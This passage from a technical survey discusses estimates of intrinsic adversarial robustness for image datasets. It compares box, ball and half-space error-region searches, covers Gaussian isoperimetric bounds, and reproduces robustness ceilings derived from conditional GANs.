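| SVHN (α = 0.05) | 0.01 | 10 | 8.83% | 6.08% | 10.17% |
| | 0.02 | 10 | 8.86% | 7.76% | 12.46% |
| | 0.03 | 10 | 8.55% | 8.88% | 13.82% |

Expanding the error region by the adversary's usual budget increases its share of test images from 1.15% to 7.24% on MNIST and from 5.94% to 18.13% on CIFAR-10. The added 12.19% on CIFAR-10 are correctly classified images within 8/255 of the error region. The remaining 81.87% are safe from the adversary.

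The SVHN figures are harder to interpret because the selected regions contained almost 9% of the test images instead of 5%. A region with a true risk of 5% might have a lower adversarial risk than the table shows.

### Why the boxes overfit

On MNIST, the adversarial risks for training and test images agree to within 0.15 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they differ by 0.8 points with 10 boxes, 2.2 with 20, 4.4 with 40 and 9.1 with 75. The budget ε grows along with the number of boxes, so it could explain some of this increase. But on Fashion-MNIST, where the number of boxes stays at 10 while ε triples, the gap only rises from 1.3 to 1.4 points, so the number of boxes is the more likely cause.

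The way the algorithm draws the boxes explains this. For CIFAR-10, each box has 3,072 widths, one for each pixel value, and the most extreme training image in the cluster determines each width. All the training images in the cluster are therefore inside the box. With 40 boxes, a cluster contains about 900 training images on average, so a new image from the same cluster has only about one chance in 900 of falling outside the permitted range at any given pixel value. But it is outside the box if it falls outside the range at even one of the 3,072 values.

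With 75 boxes, the average cluster shrinks to about 480 images, and the boxes' widths depend even more on a few extreme images. The ten MNIST clusters contain about 3,800 images each, and an MNIST image has only 784 values.

The overfitting affects the adversarial risk much more than the risk. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the risk was 5.55% on the training images and 5.94% on the test images. The error region lies outside the enlarged boxes, so a new image that falls slightly outside an original box usually isn't in it.

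For the standard budgets, adversarial risk on the test images was lowest at T = 10 for MNIST and T = 40 for CIFAR-10. More training images would allow more boxes without as much overfitting, so part of the 18.13% is probably due to the size of CIFAR-10 rather than the concentration of its distribution.

### Placing balls one at a time

For ℓ2 perturbations, the error region itself consists of T balls, which the algorithm places one at a time. Mahloujifar and colleagues used only training images as centres, because trying every point in the space is impossible.

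At each step, the algorithm considers balls centred on every training image, with a range of radii, each just large enough to contain a certain number of images that no earlier ball contains. For each candidate ball, it counts the images the ball would add to the error region and the images the same ball, with its radius increased by ε, would add to the expansion. It chooses the ball with the smallest value of the second count minus the first.

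The algorithm also must reach a total probability of α with T balls, so each ball must contain at least an equal share of the images still needed, and at most all of them. With 60,000 training images, α = 0.01 and T = 20, the error region must contain 600 images, so the first ball must contain between 30 and 600.

This search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never moves a ball afterwards. A ball that looks best at the start may therefore rule out a better combination later. The running time also grows with the square of the number of images, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left improving it to later work.

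The next table compares the balls with the half spaces of Gilmer and colleagues for the cases where Mahloujifar and colleagues report both. Each cell shows the risk and then the adversarial risk on test images.

| Dataset | ε | Half space | Balls | Number of balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (α = 0.01) | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% | 20 |
| | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% | 20 |
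| | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (α = 0.05) | 0.2453 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% | 5 |
| | 0.4905 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% | 5 |
| | 0.9810 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (α = 0.05) | 1.58 | – | 5.07% → 7.77% | 10 |
| | 3.16 | – | 4.99% → 16.23% | 10 |
| | 4.74 | – | 5.21% → 20.10% | 10 |
| SVHN (α = 0.05) | 0.3127 | – | 6.92% → 7.34% | 10 |
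| | 0.6254 | – | 7.30% → 8.16% | 10 |
| | 0.9381 | – | 7.56% → 8.94% | 10 |

On MNIST, the balls have about half the adversarial risk of the half space, for example 4.15% against 9.73% at ε = 3.16. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.4905, the balls also have the lower adversarial risk, 5.83% against 5.93%, but only because they start from a lower risk. Expansion adds 0.69 points to the risk of the balls and 0.66 to that of the half space, and it also adds slightly less to the half space at the other two CIFAR-10 budgets. These differences are only 3 to 24 of the 10,000 test images, too few to show that either method is better on CIFAR-10.

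The balls overfit much less than the boxes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.9810, the adversarial risk was 6.38% on the training images and 6.56% on the test images. The MNIST regions still overfit somewhat, containing 1.25% of the training images but only 1.02% to 1.07% of the test images. A search that stopped at exactly 1% of the training images might therefore have produced a region with a true risk below 1%.

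### Does a much better set exist?

Each row in these tables describes an actual set, so a set with roughly the listed risk and an expansion this small exists, up to the sampling error of the test images. Concentration therefore does not prevent a classifier with a risk of about 6% from reaching roughly 82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the Fashion-MNIST row at ε = 3.16, 4.99% is just below the required 5%.

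The sets in these rows are not necessarily close to the best possible, and the ℓ2 results indicate that some of the box estimates are far from it. If an ℓ∞ adversary changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 4/255, the ℓ2 length of the whole change is at most 4/255 × √3072, or about 0.87. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.9810 can therefore make any of the same changes.

The five balls found for that ℓ2 budget contain 6.56% of the test images once expanded. Expanding them by 4/255 in ℓ∞ instead can't capture more than this, whereas the 20 boxes gave 13.66%. By the same argument, the balls capture at most 5.83% at 2/255, against 8.13% for the boxes. The half space would do about as well as the balls in both cases.

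An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. The largest ℓ2 budget tested on CIFAR-10 was 0.9810, so this argument doesn't improve on the 18.13%. Prescott and colleagues later found a half space with a risk of 5.22% whose expansion at 8/255 contains only 6.28% of the test images.

### Could a trained classifier have such an error region?

Neither search uses the images' labels, so a box may contain more than one class. A classifier whose errors all lie outside the enlarged boxes would have to label every point inside them correctly, including points that don't look like any photograph. If a box contained both cats and dogs, the classifier would have to reproduce the true boundary between them exactly.

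A small mistake in that boundary would add errors inside a dense cluster, where the expansion could be large because many images lie nearby. The box and ball estimates leave out this difficulty because they assume the classifier can place its errors anywhere.

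## Why do half spaces give much lower estimates of the unavoidable risk?

The region outside 40 boxes has a very large boundary. Each box has two faces for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, for a total of 245,760 faces, and the region can take in images through any of them as it expands. Prescott and colleagues instead searched among half spaces, which have one flat face. They chose half spaces on theoretical grounds, since for Gaussian data no set of the same probability grows more slowly.

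### Why a flat boundary grows least

This fact is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gave the formula in the worked example earlier. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved it in 1974, and Borell proved it independently in 1975. Let γ be the standard normal distribution in n dimensions, E any set and ε an ℓ2 budget. Then

γ(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(γ(E)) + ε),

with equality for half spaces.

Expanding a set by a very small distance ε increases its probability by about ε times its Gaussian perimeter, which is the probability density added up along its boundary. The table compares four sets of probability 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions.

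| Set | Gaussian perimeter | Probability after expanding by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half space | 0.103 | 26% |
| Two half spaces facing opposite ways | 0.117 | 34% |
| Ball centred on a typical draw | 0.119 | 31% |
| Ball centred on the mean | 0.146 | 41% |

The further a ball's centre lies from the mean, the flatter its surface is where the data are, and the more slowly its probability grows as it expands. A half space is the limit as the centre moves to infinity. A search that centres its balls on data points, as the ℓ2 search of Mahloujifar and colleagues did, can't reach this limit on Gaussian data.

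Ehrhard symmetrization is one way to prove that half spaces have the smallest perimeter. It divides the space into parallel lines and replaces the part of E on each line with a half-line of the same Gaussian probability, with all the half-lines pointing the same way. According to *Approximation and relaxation of perimeter in the Wiener space* (2011), this preserves the probability of the set and lowers its perimeter, and only half spaces reach the minimum. *On the existence of extremals for Moser type inequalities in Gauss space* (2020) also reports that half spaces are the only minimizers.

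The result for small ε extends to any ε because expanding a half space gives another half space. The half space therefore has the lowest possible growth rate for its current probability throughout the expansion, so any set that starts with the same probability has at least as much probability after the same expansion.

The inequality also follows from a stronger one, which *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) states as the Ehrhard–Borell inequality. For sets A and B and a weight λ between 0 and 1, let λA + (1 − λ)B be the set of all weighted averages of a point in A and a point in B. Then

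Φ⁻¹(γ(λA + (1 − λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A)) + (1 − λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B)).

The isoperimetric inequality follows from taking A to be E magnified by 1/λ and B to be a ball of radius ε/(1 − λ) around the origin, then letting λ approach 1. For these sets, the weighted averages are exactly the points of E(ε). As λ approaches 1, A shrinks back to E, so the first term on the right approaches Φ⁻¹(γ(E)). The ball's radius r grows without bound, and Φ⁻¹ of the ball's probability is close to r when r is large, so the second term approaches ε.

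### Correlated data and other norms

Pixels in real images are correlated, and the usual budgets are in ℓ∞. Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to any Gaussian distribution ν with a positive definite covariance matrix Σ and to any ℓp norm with p at least 2, including ℓ∞:

ν(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/‖Σ^½‖ₚ).

Multiplying a standard normal draw by Σ^½ and adding the mean θ gives a draw from ν. The norm ‖Σ^½‖ₚ is the largest factor by which Σ^½ can lengthen a vector, with length measured in ℓp. The larger this norm, the weaker the guaranteed growth.

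The proof has two steps:

1. **Change the norm.** For p ≥ 2, the ℓp length of a vector is never greater than its ℓ2 length. Every perturbation that fits an ℓ2 budget therefore fits the same ℓp budget, and the ℓp expansion of a set contains its ℓ2 expansion. So the original inequality also holds for ℓp when the data are standard normal.
2. **Undo the stretching.** Map each point x of E to Σ^(−½)(x − θ), and let A be the resulting set. Its probability under the standard normal distribution equals ν(E). If we move a point of A by η and then stretch the space back, the move becomes at most η‖Σ^½‖ₚ long. With η = ε/‖Σ^½‖ₚ, the move stays within ε. E(ε) therefore contains the stretched copy of A(η), and step 1 applied to A gives the result.

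Both steps replace a set with a smaller one inside it, so the bound can be lower than the true concentration. Prescott and colleagues identify two cases where a half space attains the bound. For a standard normal distribution and p > 2, the best set contains the points where one chosen coordinate is below a threshold. The shortest way into this set is to change that coordinate alone, and this change has the same size in every norm. For correlated data and an ℓ2 budget, the best half space has its boundary perpendicular to the top principal component. The bound then depends on ε divided by the standard deviation along that component.

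### The distance from an image to a half space

A half space is the set of points x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a vector of ℓ2 length 1 and b sets the position of the boundary. An image outside it has a positive score s = w·x + b, and the adversary has to lower that score by s to move the image into the half space.

Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation z can do:

|w·z| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖z‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

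The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The inequality means that no perturbation shorter than s/‖w‖_q can lower the score by s, and some perturbation of exactly that length lowers it by s. For ℓ∞ the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and the best perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, s/‖w‖₁, up or down depending on the sign of the matching entry of w.

The distance is therefore s/‖w‖_q, and the ε-expansion contains the points with w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖_q. This is a parallel half space, so checking whether an image lies in it takes one multiplication and one addition per pixel value. The formula also covers perturbed images whose pixel values fall outside the permitted range. An adversary limited to valid images can reach the original half space from no more images than the expansion contains, so the estimate remains an upper bound on the unavoidable risk.

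Expanding a half space by ε under ℓ2 moves its boundary by ε, whatever the direction of its unit normal w. Under ℓ∞, the boundary moves by ε‖w‖₁. This distance is ε if w points along a single pixel axis, and √n times ε if w gives all n pixel values equal weight, which is about 55ε for CIFAR-10.

A half space that weights all pixel values equally is a simple example, though it is not the one the algorithm found. Suppose the error region is the darkest 5% of images, ranked by mean brightness. An adversary who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can lower the mean brightness by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, so expanding the region adds only images whose mean brightness is within 0.031 above the cutoff. If mean brightness were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.12, the region would grow from 5% to 8.3%.

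In this illustration the boundary moves by 55 times ε, but images also differ from one another a great deal along the equal-weight direction. The growth of a half space depends on the ratio of these two quantities:

ε‖w‖_q / (standard deviation of w·x).

For Gaussian data under ℓ∞, this ratio is smallest in the direction w that maximizes the variance of w·x with ‖w‖₁ fixed. This variance is a convex function of w, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region, and each corner is a single-pixel direction. The best half space therefore thresholds the pixel whose value varies most, even if the pixels are strongly correlated.

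CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If a pixel's values were normally distributed with that standard deviation, expanding a half space that contains 5% of them by this budget would raise its share to 6.4%. Real pixel values are bounded and far from normal, but the calculation explains why we should not expect a large increase.

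The theorem does not show that half spaces are optimal for such data. For 3,072 values with this standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it guarantees growth only from 5% to 5.03%. The best set of any shape would grow to between 5.03% and 6.4%.

### How the algorithm searches

Testing every direction in 3,072 dimensions is impossible, so Prescott and colleagues use principal components to generate a limited number of candidates:

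1. Compute the covariance matrix of the training images and its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them.
2. For each component, raise the absolute value of every entry to a power s, keep the original signs, and rescale the result to ℓ2 length 1. Repeat this for a range of powers.
3. For each resulting direction w, set the threshold at the α-quantile of the scores, so that a fraction α of the training images falls in the half space.
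4. Count the training images in the expanded half space, using the distance formula, and keep the half space with the lowest count.

Raising a component's entries to a power s turns its direction towards a pixel axis. In two dimensions, the component (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.87, 0.49) at s = 2, (0.95, 0.30) at s = 4 and nearly (1, 0.1) at s = 8. Its ℓ1 norm falls from 1.4 to about 1.1, so an ℓ∞ adversary moves the boundary less. The images may also vary less along the new direction, so the search looks for the best compromise between a small ℓ1 norm and a large variance. Under ℓ2 the norm of w is always 1, so for Gaussian data the unaltered top component is the best choice.

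Standard normal data in 784 dimensions illustrate the effect of the powers. All directions have the same variance, so the principal components of a sample point in essentially arbitrary directions and have an ℓ1 norm of about 22. With ε = 1, the boundary of a half space defined by such a component moves by about 22 standard deviations, and the expanded half space contains practically every draw. A high power reduces the norm to nearly 1, so the boundary moves by only about one standard deviation.

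The algorithm follows one path through the space of directions for each of the n components and tries only some points on each path, so it may miss the best half space. Computing the components takes time of order mn² + n³ for m images, and testing one candidate takes time of order mn. Prescott and colleagues found that small changes to the power barely affected the result, so they increased it in larger steps to save time. Their convergence curve for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 still took about two days, because it required repeated searches on samples of different sizes. The box method would have taken at least five times as long.

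Larger images would require much more computation and memory. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a common input size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The n³ term would be almost 118,000 times larger, and the covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries. Restricting the search to a few leading components, or to single pixels, would avoid most of this work but test fewer directions.

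### A test with a known answer

Prescott and colleagues drew 30,000 points from the standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions and set an ℓ∞ budget of 1, equal to one standard deviation of each coordinate. The extended inequality gives the exact concentration for this case.

| α | True value | Half spaces | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25.95% | 26.37% | 89.75% |
| 0.5 | 84.13% | 84.18% | No useful result |

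The half space found for α = 0.05 contained 5.20% of the test points on average, slightly more than the required 5%. An optimal half space of that size would expand to about 26.6%, so the estimate is slightly above the true value because of the threshold, not a poor direction. At α = 0.5, every region the box method found expanded to cover the whole sample.

The boxes fail on this problem because of how the algorithm searches for them. An axis-aligned half space is almost the same as the region outside a huge box with one face cutting through the data and all other faces far away. The family that Mahloujifar and colleagues chose therefore contained sets practically as good as the optimum, but their algorithm draws the smallest box around each cluster, which brings all the faces close to the data.

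A calculation for one cube centred on the mean gives a similar result. For the region outside the cube to have probability 5%, the cube's faces must lie about four standard deviations from the mean. Expanding that region moves the faces in to about three. A single coordinate rarely goes beyond that distance, but at least one of the 784 does in about 89% of draws.

### Results for images

For the image datasets, Prescott and colleagues randomly split all the images into training and test halves and repeated the experiment five times. They used the same values of α and ε as Mahloujifar and colleagues. The table shows averages on the test images, with the adversarial risks from the earlier box search for comparison.

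| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Half space: risk | Half space: adversarial risk | Boxes: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (α = 0.01) | 0.1 | 1.22% | 1.35% | 3.64% |
| | 0.2 | 1.24% | 1.52% | 5.89% |
| | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% | 7.24% |
| | 0.4 | 1.27% | 1.98% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 (α = 0.05) | 2/255 | 5.14% | 5.28% | 8.13% |
| | 4/255 | 5.22% | 5.68% | 13.66% |
| | 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% | 18.13% |
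| | 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% | 28.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (α = 0.05) | 0.1 | 5.33% | 6.04% | 11.56% |
| | 0.2 | 5.34% | 6.82% | 14.82% |
| | 0.3 | 5.24% | 8.01% | 18.87% |
| SVHN (α = 0.05) | 0.01 | 5.23% | 5.56% | 10.17% |

(For Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, Prescott and colleagues list 17.46% for the boxes, which is the earlier figure for training images.)

At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, expansion adds 1.06 percentage points to the half space and 12.19 to the boxes. At the standard MNIST budget, it adds 0.50 points to the half space and 6.09 to the boxes. The half spaces' risk on new images is also close to the intended risk, because fitting them involves only setting a threshold and choosing from a limited list of directions.

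Most MNIST pixel values are close to 0 or 1, which helps against ℓ∞ adversaries. As an illustration, suppose a set contains the images in which one rarely inked pixel has a value of at least 0.7. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 adds only the few images in which that pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.7. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 4.74 could change the pixel from 0 to 1, so the same set would expand to include every image.

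This difference between the norms is a reason not to assume that half spaces are always the best family. On MNIST under ℓ2, the balls had about half the adversarial risk of the half space along the top principal component. Prescott and colleagues ran their experiments only for ℓ∞, although their algorithm accepts any ℓp norm.

Zhang and Evans later used the half-space search as a baseline on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5, and α from 0.01 to 0.15. They searched on half of the 10,000 test images and measured on the other half. For 8% risk and ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, their estimate of the limit without labels was about 90% robust accuracy. A classifier with 8% risk cannot exceed 92%, so concentration lowers the limit by only about two points.

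They also ran a different search that ignores labels, in which the error region lies inside a few cubes centred on images, like the earlier balls. With ten cubes at 8/255, the region contained 4.76% of the held-out images and its expansion 7.64%. With five cubes at 16/255, the figures were 5.30% and 12.11%. The cubes grow more than the half spaces but far less than the regions outside the boxes. An error region that does not surround the data is therefore enough for most of the improvement on the 18.13%, even without a flat boundary.

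For ℓ2, the same kind of search with five balls found a region containing 5.67% of the held-out images, with an adversarial risk of 8.18% at a budget of 1.5. This increase is also small, and the budget is larger than the ℓ2 budgets Mahloujifar and colleagues had tested on CIFAR-10.

### Why an estimate close to α leaves little to find

With the boxes, the reported 18.13% was consistent with a true value of 6% or of 17%. But the true value can't be below α, so an estimate close to α leaves only a narrow range for it.

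For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the concentration function at α = 0.05 lies between 5% and about 6.3%, so the intrinsic robustness lies between about 93.7% and 95%. For MNIST at 0.3, the intrinsic robustness lies between about 98.2% and 99%. Sampling error makes the lower ends of these robustness ranges slightly uncertain. With 30,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 6.28% estimate of the concentration function has a standard error of about 0.14 points, close to the 0.13-point variation that Prescott and colleagues observed between random splits.

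A better search, a richer set family or more computing time could lower the estimate by at most 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on MNIST. The possible reduction is larger for Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the estimate of 8.01% is three points above α, and it generally grows with the budget.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how properties of datasets affect robustness, mentions one author's earlier suspicion that MNIST may be highly concentrated. The half-space results rule this out under ℓ∞ with α = 0.01 and budgets up to 0.4.

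### Does concentration explain why trained networks are fragile?

Prescott and colleagues write in the abstract that their estimates provide further evidence that "rules out" concentration as a possible explanation for the vulnerability of the best classifiers. In the closing section they make the weaker claim that concentration is "not the sole cause".

The estimates are strong evidence against the claim that concentration makes fragility unavoidable. That claim requires every set of probability 5% to grow substantially, so a single set that grows by only about a percentage point refutes it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues loses about 40 points of accuracy to the adversary, and concentration explains very little of that loss.

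But h is a minimum, so it can be low even if almost every other set grows quickly. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian example, a half space across one axis grows from 5% to 26%, while a half space in a typical direction grows from 5% to nearly 100%. The MNIST half space that Gilmer and colleagues placed along a direction of low variation is an example with real data. If training tends to leave errors in sets like these, the geometry of the data still contributes to the fragility of trained networks, even though it does not make fragility inevitable.

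The evidence also doesn't show how to obtain the robust classifier, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may or may not be learnable. In the dark-image illustration, this classifier would misclassify every very dark picture, including the easy ones, and no others. Zhang and Evans object that this ignores the labels, which determine where a real classifier is likely to err.

Estimates computed from a dataset may also not hold for the distribution behind it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) raises this concern about robustness bounds that researchers computed by giving each image from two CIFAR-10 classes probability 1/N. The half-space estimates are less exposed to this problem, because a single flat cut cannot pick out individual images and the reported figures come from images the search did not use. They still describe only the kind of image that CIFAR-10 contains, at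 32 × 32 pixels.

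## What do estimates based on generative models show for MNIST and ImageNet-like images?

The half-space search found an error region on CIFAR-10 that hardly grows, but no search over sets can establish an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used trained image generators to calculate upper bounds for generated handwritten digits and for generated pictures from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained networks on the same generated images to see how close their robust accuracy came to these bounds.

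Their generators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, called the noise vector, into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator to make this harder. A conditional generator also takes a class label as input, so it acts as a separate function gᵢ for each class i.

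To produce an image, we pick class i with probability pᵢ, draw a noise vector z from the standard normal distribution and compute gᵢ(z), where gᵢ is the generator for class i. If the generators are smooth, the isoperimetric inequality for the noise carries over to the images, as in the earlier theorem of Fawzi and colleagues.

### From noise to images

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. A few unusual noise vectors could make this constant enormous for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a local version that allows exceptions. A generator g is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

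Pr [ ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z′ − z‖ for every z′ within distance r of z ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is a random noise vector. The theorem allows any distance between images, and the experiments use ℓ2.

Let αᵢ be the error rate of a classifier f on images of class i, and let Lᵢ be the local Lipschitz constant of gᵢ. If r·Lᵢ is at least ε for every class, then

adversarial risk of f ≥ Σ pᵢ Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ,

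with the sum over all classes. The proof has four steps:

1. **Split the images by class.** The probability of the expanded error region E(ε) is the average of its probabilities within the classes, weighted by pᵢ. It is therefore enough to bound one class at a time.
2. **Translate errors into noise.** Let Aᵢ be the set of noise vectors that gᵢ turns into misclassified images. Its probability under the standard normal distribution is αᵢ.
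3. **Expand in the noise space.** By the isoperimetric inequality, the set of noise vectors within ε/Lᵢ of Aᵢ has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ).
4. **Return to the images.** Take a noise vector z from this expanded set. Some z′ in Aᵢ lies within ε/Lᵢ of z, and this distance is at most r. If z satisfies the local Lipschitz condition, the images gᵢ(z) and gᵢ(z′) differ by at most Lᵢ × ε/Lᵢ = ε, so gᵢ(z) lies in E(ε). At most a fraction δ of the noise vectors violate the condition, which accounts for the −δ.

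The misclassified image gᵢ(z′) in the last step is an output of the generator, so the bound holds even for an adversary who can use only generated images.

### Two ceilings

The theorem's upper bound on robust accuracy depends on how we define the minimum error rate. Let L be the largest of the constants Lᵢ.

The *per-class ceiling* applies to classifiers that err on at least a fraction α of the images in every class:

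robust accuracy ≤ 1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

This is the formula for Gaussian data from the worked example, with the budget divided by L and an allowance for exceptions.

The *overall ceiling* applies to classifiers whose total risk is at least α, however they distribute their errors. This is the class of classifiers that the set-based estimates cover. The function Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε/L) is concave in u, so the first errors in a class add the most adversarial risk and later ones add less. The bound on adversarial risk is therefore lowest when all the errors fall in a single class, which gives

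robust accuracy ≤ 1 + δ − minᵢ { pᵢ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/pᵢ) + ε/L) }.

This formula requires α to be no larger than any pᵢ, because a class cannot contain more errors than images. If α is larger, the arrangement of errors that reduces robustness least fills whole classes. A class that the classifier always gets wrong has no correctly classified images that a perturbation could turn into errors, and the theorem does not count nearby images from other classes. With ten equal classes and α = 0.1, the classifier could misclassify all of one class and nothing else, so the overall ceiling would be the trivial 90%.

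### Why one generator per class helps

A single generator for all classes would need a large Lipschitz constant. Suppose two classes of images lie at least 10 apart, each has probability 49.5%, and the remaining 1% of images lie between them. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, every noise vector within 10/L of one that produces the first class yields either an image of that class or an in-between image. By the isoperimetric inequality, these noise vectors have total probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.495) + 10/L). That probability can't exceed 50.5%, so L must be at least about 400.

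*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) shows that, in general, the less probability a distribution has between its clusters, the larger the Lipschitz constant of any generator that reproduces it. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026) identifies where in the noise space the generator has to be steep, with bounds that don't depend on the dimension of the noise or the images. A conditional generator doesn't have to be steep between classes because it can jump from one to another when the label changes, so each gᵢ only has to cover the variation within a class.

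On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured a local Lipschitz constant of 27.01 for an ordinary GAN without class labels. The constants for a conditional generator ranged from 7.8 for the digits 3 and 7 to 11.0 for the digit 5. When they used 27.01 in the earlier theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, the upper bound on robustness was above 100% at every ℓ2 budget up to 3.0.

That result depends on which version of the earlier theorem we use. When no class has more than half the images, a simplified formula guarantees that at least a fraction

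1 − √(π/2) exp(−(ε/L)²/2)

of images lie within ε of a point where the classifier's prediction changes. At ε = 3.0 and L = 27.01 this is −0.25, which is no guarantee at all. But the formula says nothing useful until ε/L exceeds about 0.67, so it would also fail at this budget with the conditional generator's constant of 11.0. Fawzi and colleagues' general formula, which the simplified one approximates, still gives a guarantee of about 18% for ten equally common classes at L = 27.01.

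This 18% isn't comparable with the new ceilings because it counts every change in prediction. A smooth generator without labels produces some images between a 4 and a 9, and even a perfect classifier must change its answer somewhere among them. The error-region definition doesn't count these correct changes.

Fawzi and colleagues also calculated robustness limits for real datasets, using a GAN without labels that takes 100-dimensional noise vectors as input. For ten equally likely classes, at least a quarter of the noise vectors lie within 0.158 of a prediction change, since 10 × (Φ(1.282 + 0.158) − 0.9) is about 0.25. A typical noise vector has length 10, so this distance is 1.6% of its length. For the networks they tested on CIFAR-10, the distance was between 0.25% and 0.36%, less than a quarter of the limit.

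For CIFAR-10 images, the limit was 10% of the typical image length: an adversary could change the prediction on a quarter of images with perturbations no larger than that. Perturbations of 0.2% were enough to do this to an adversarially trained network. The gap between the limit and the best network was therefore a factor of 50 for images, compared with about 4 for noise. Fawzi and colleagues considered their smoothness assumption conservative and the image limit probably too high.

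### Measuring the Lipschitz constant

Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large neural network, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each class they did the following:

1. Draw 1,000 random noise vectors.
2. For each one, draw 2,000 neighbours within distance 0.5 and generate their images.
3. Divide the distance between each neighbour's image and the original vector's image by the distance between the two noise vectors. Keep the largest of the 2,000 ratios.
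4. Sort the 1,000 resulting values and take the 99.9th percentile, which corresponds to δ = 0.001.

The constants for the ImageNet classes, averaged over ten repetitions, ranged from 9.4 for bullfrogs to 14.9 for pickup trucks, with standard deviations of up to 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure underestimates the constant. The local Lipschitz condition covers every neighbour, and 2,000 random ones are unlikely to include the worst. The ImageNet generator has 120 noise dimensions. If it were steep in only one direction and flat in the rest, the random neighbour closest to that direction would typically capture about a third of the true slope. Sampling would recover the full slope if the generator were equally steep in every direction, and a real generator falls somewhere between these extremes.

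The neighbours are also drawn uniformly from a ball in 120 dimensions, where almost all the volume is near the surface, so they lie almost 0.5 away from the original vector. The proof uses only distances up to ε/L, which is 0.2 for the pickup class at ε = 3.0. A generator can change more per unit of distance over short distances than over longer ones, so neighbours this far away can miss abrupt changes.

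The 99.9th percentile is also hard to estimate from 1,000 values because the estimate depends on the one or two largest. Even the largest of 1,000 values falls below the true 99.9th percentile in about 37% of samples.

If the measured L is too small, ε/L is too large and the calculated ceiling is too low. A classifier could then exceed the published figure without contradicting the theorem, so the figures are estimates, not certified limits. The error is limited because no classifier with a risk of α can exceed 1 − α. For α = 0.15 and ε = 3.0, correcting L could raise the ceiling from the published 80.0% to at most 85%. If the true L were three times the measured value, the ceiling would be 83.5%.

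Other parts of the calculation raise the ceiling. The 99.9th percentile describes one of the steepest places in the noise space, and most images come from flatter places where the adversary can move further. Using the largest constant for every class also raises the ceiling, which would be about 78.6% at ε = 3.0 with the ten separate constants. The true limit for the generated images could therefore be above or below the published number.

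### Reproducing a published ceiling

For the ImageNet images, Zhang and colleagues set α = 0.15, close to the error rate of their best network. At ε = 3.0 their ceiling is 80.0%. There are ten classes with a probability of about 0.1 each, so the overall formula would need Φ⁻¹(0.15/0.1), the inverse of a probability of 1.5, which doesn't exist. The number must come from the per-class formula:

1. The largest constant is 14.9, so ε/L = 3/14.9 = 0.201.
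2. Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.036, and adding 0.201 gives −0.835.
3. Φ(−0.835) = 0.202.
4. The ceiling is 1 + 0.001 − 0.202 = 0.799, or 79.9%.

The 0.1-point difference is small enough to come from rounding in the constant. For the generated MNIST digits, α is 0.015, so both formulas are valid, but again only the per-class formula reproduces the published numbers. The table compares them. Where α exceeds a class's share, the overall ceiling assumes that the classifier misclassifies one whole class and half of another.

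| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Published ceiling | Per-class formula | Overall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST (α = 0.015) | 1.0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| | 2.0 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| | 3.0 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet10 (α = 0.15) | 1.0 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| | 2.0 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
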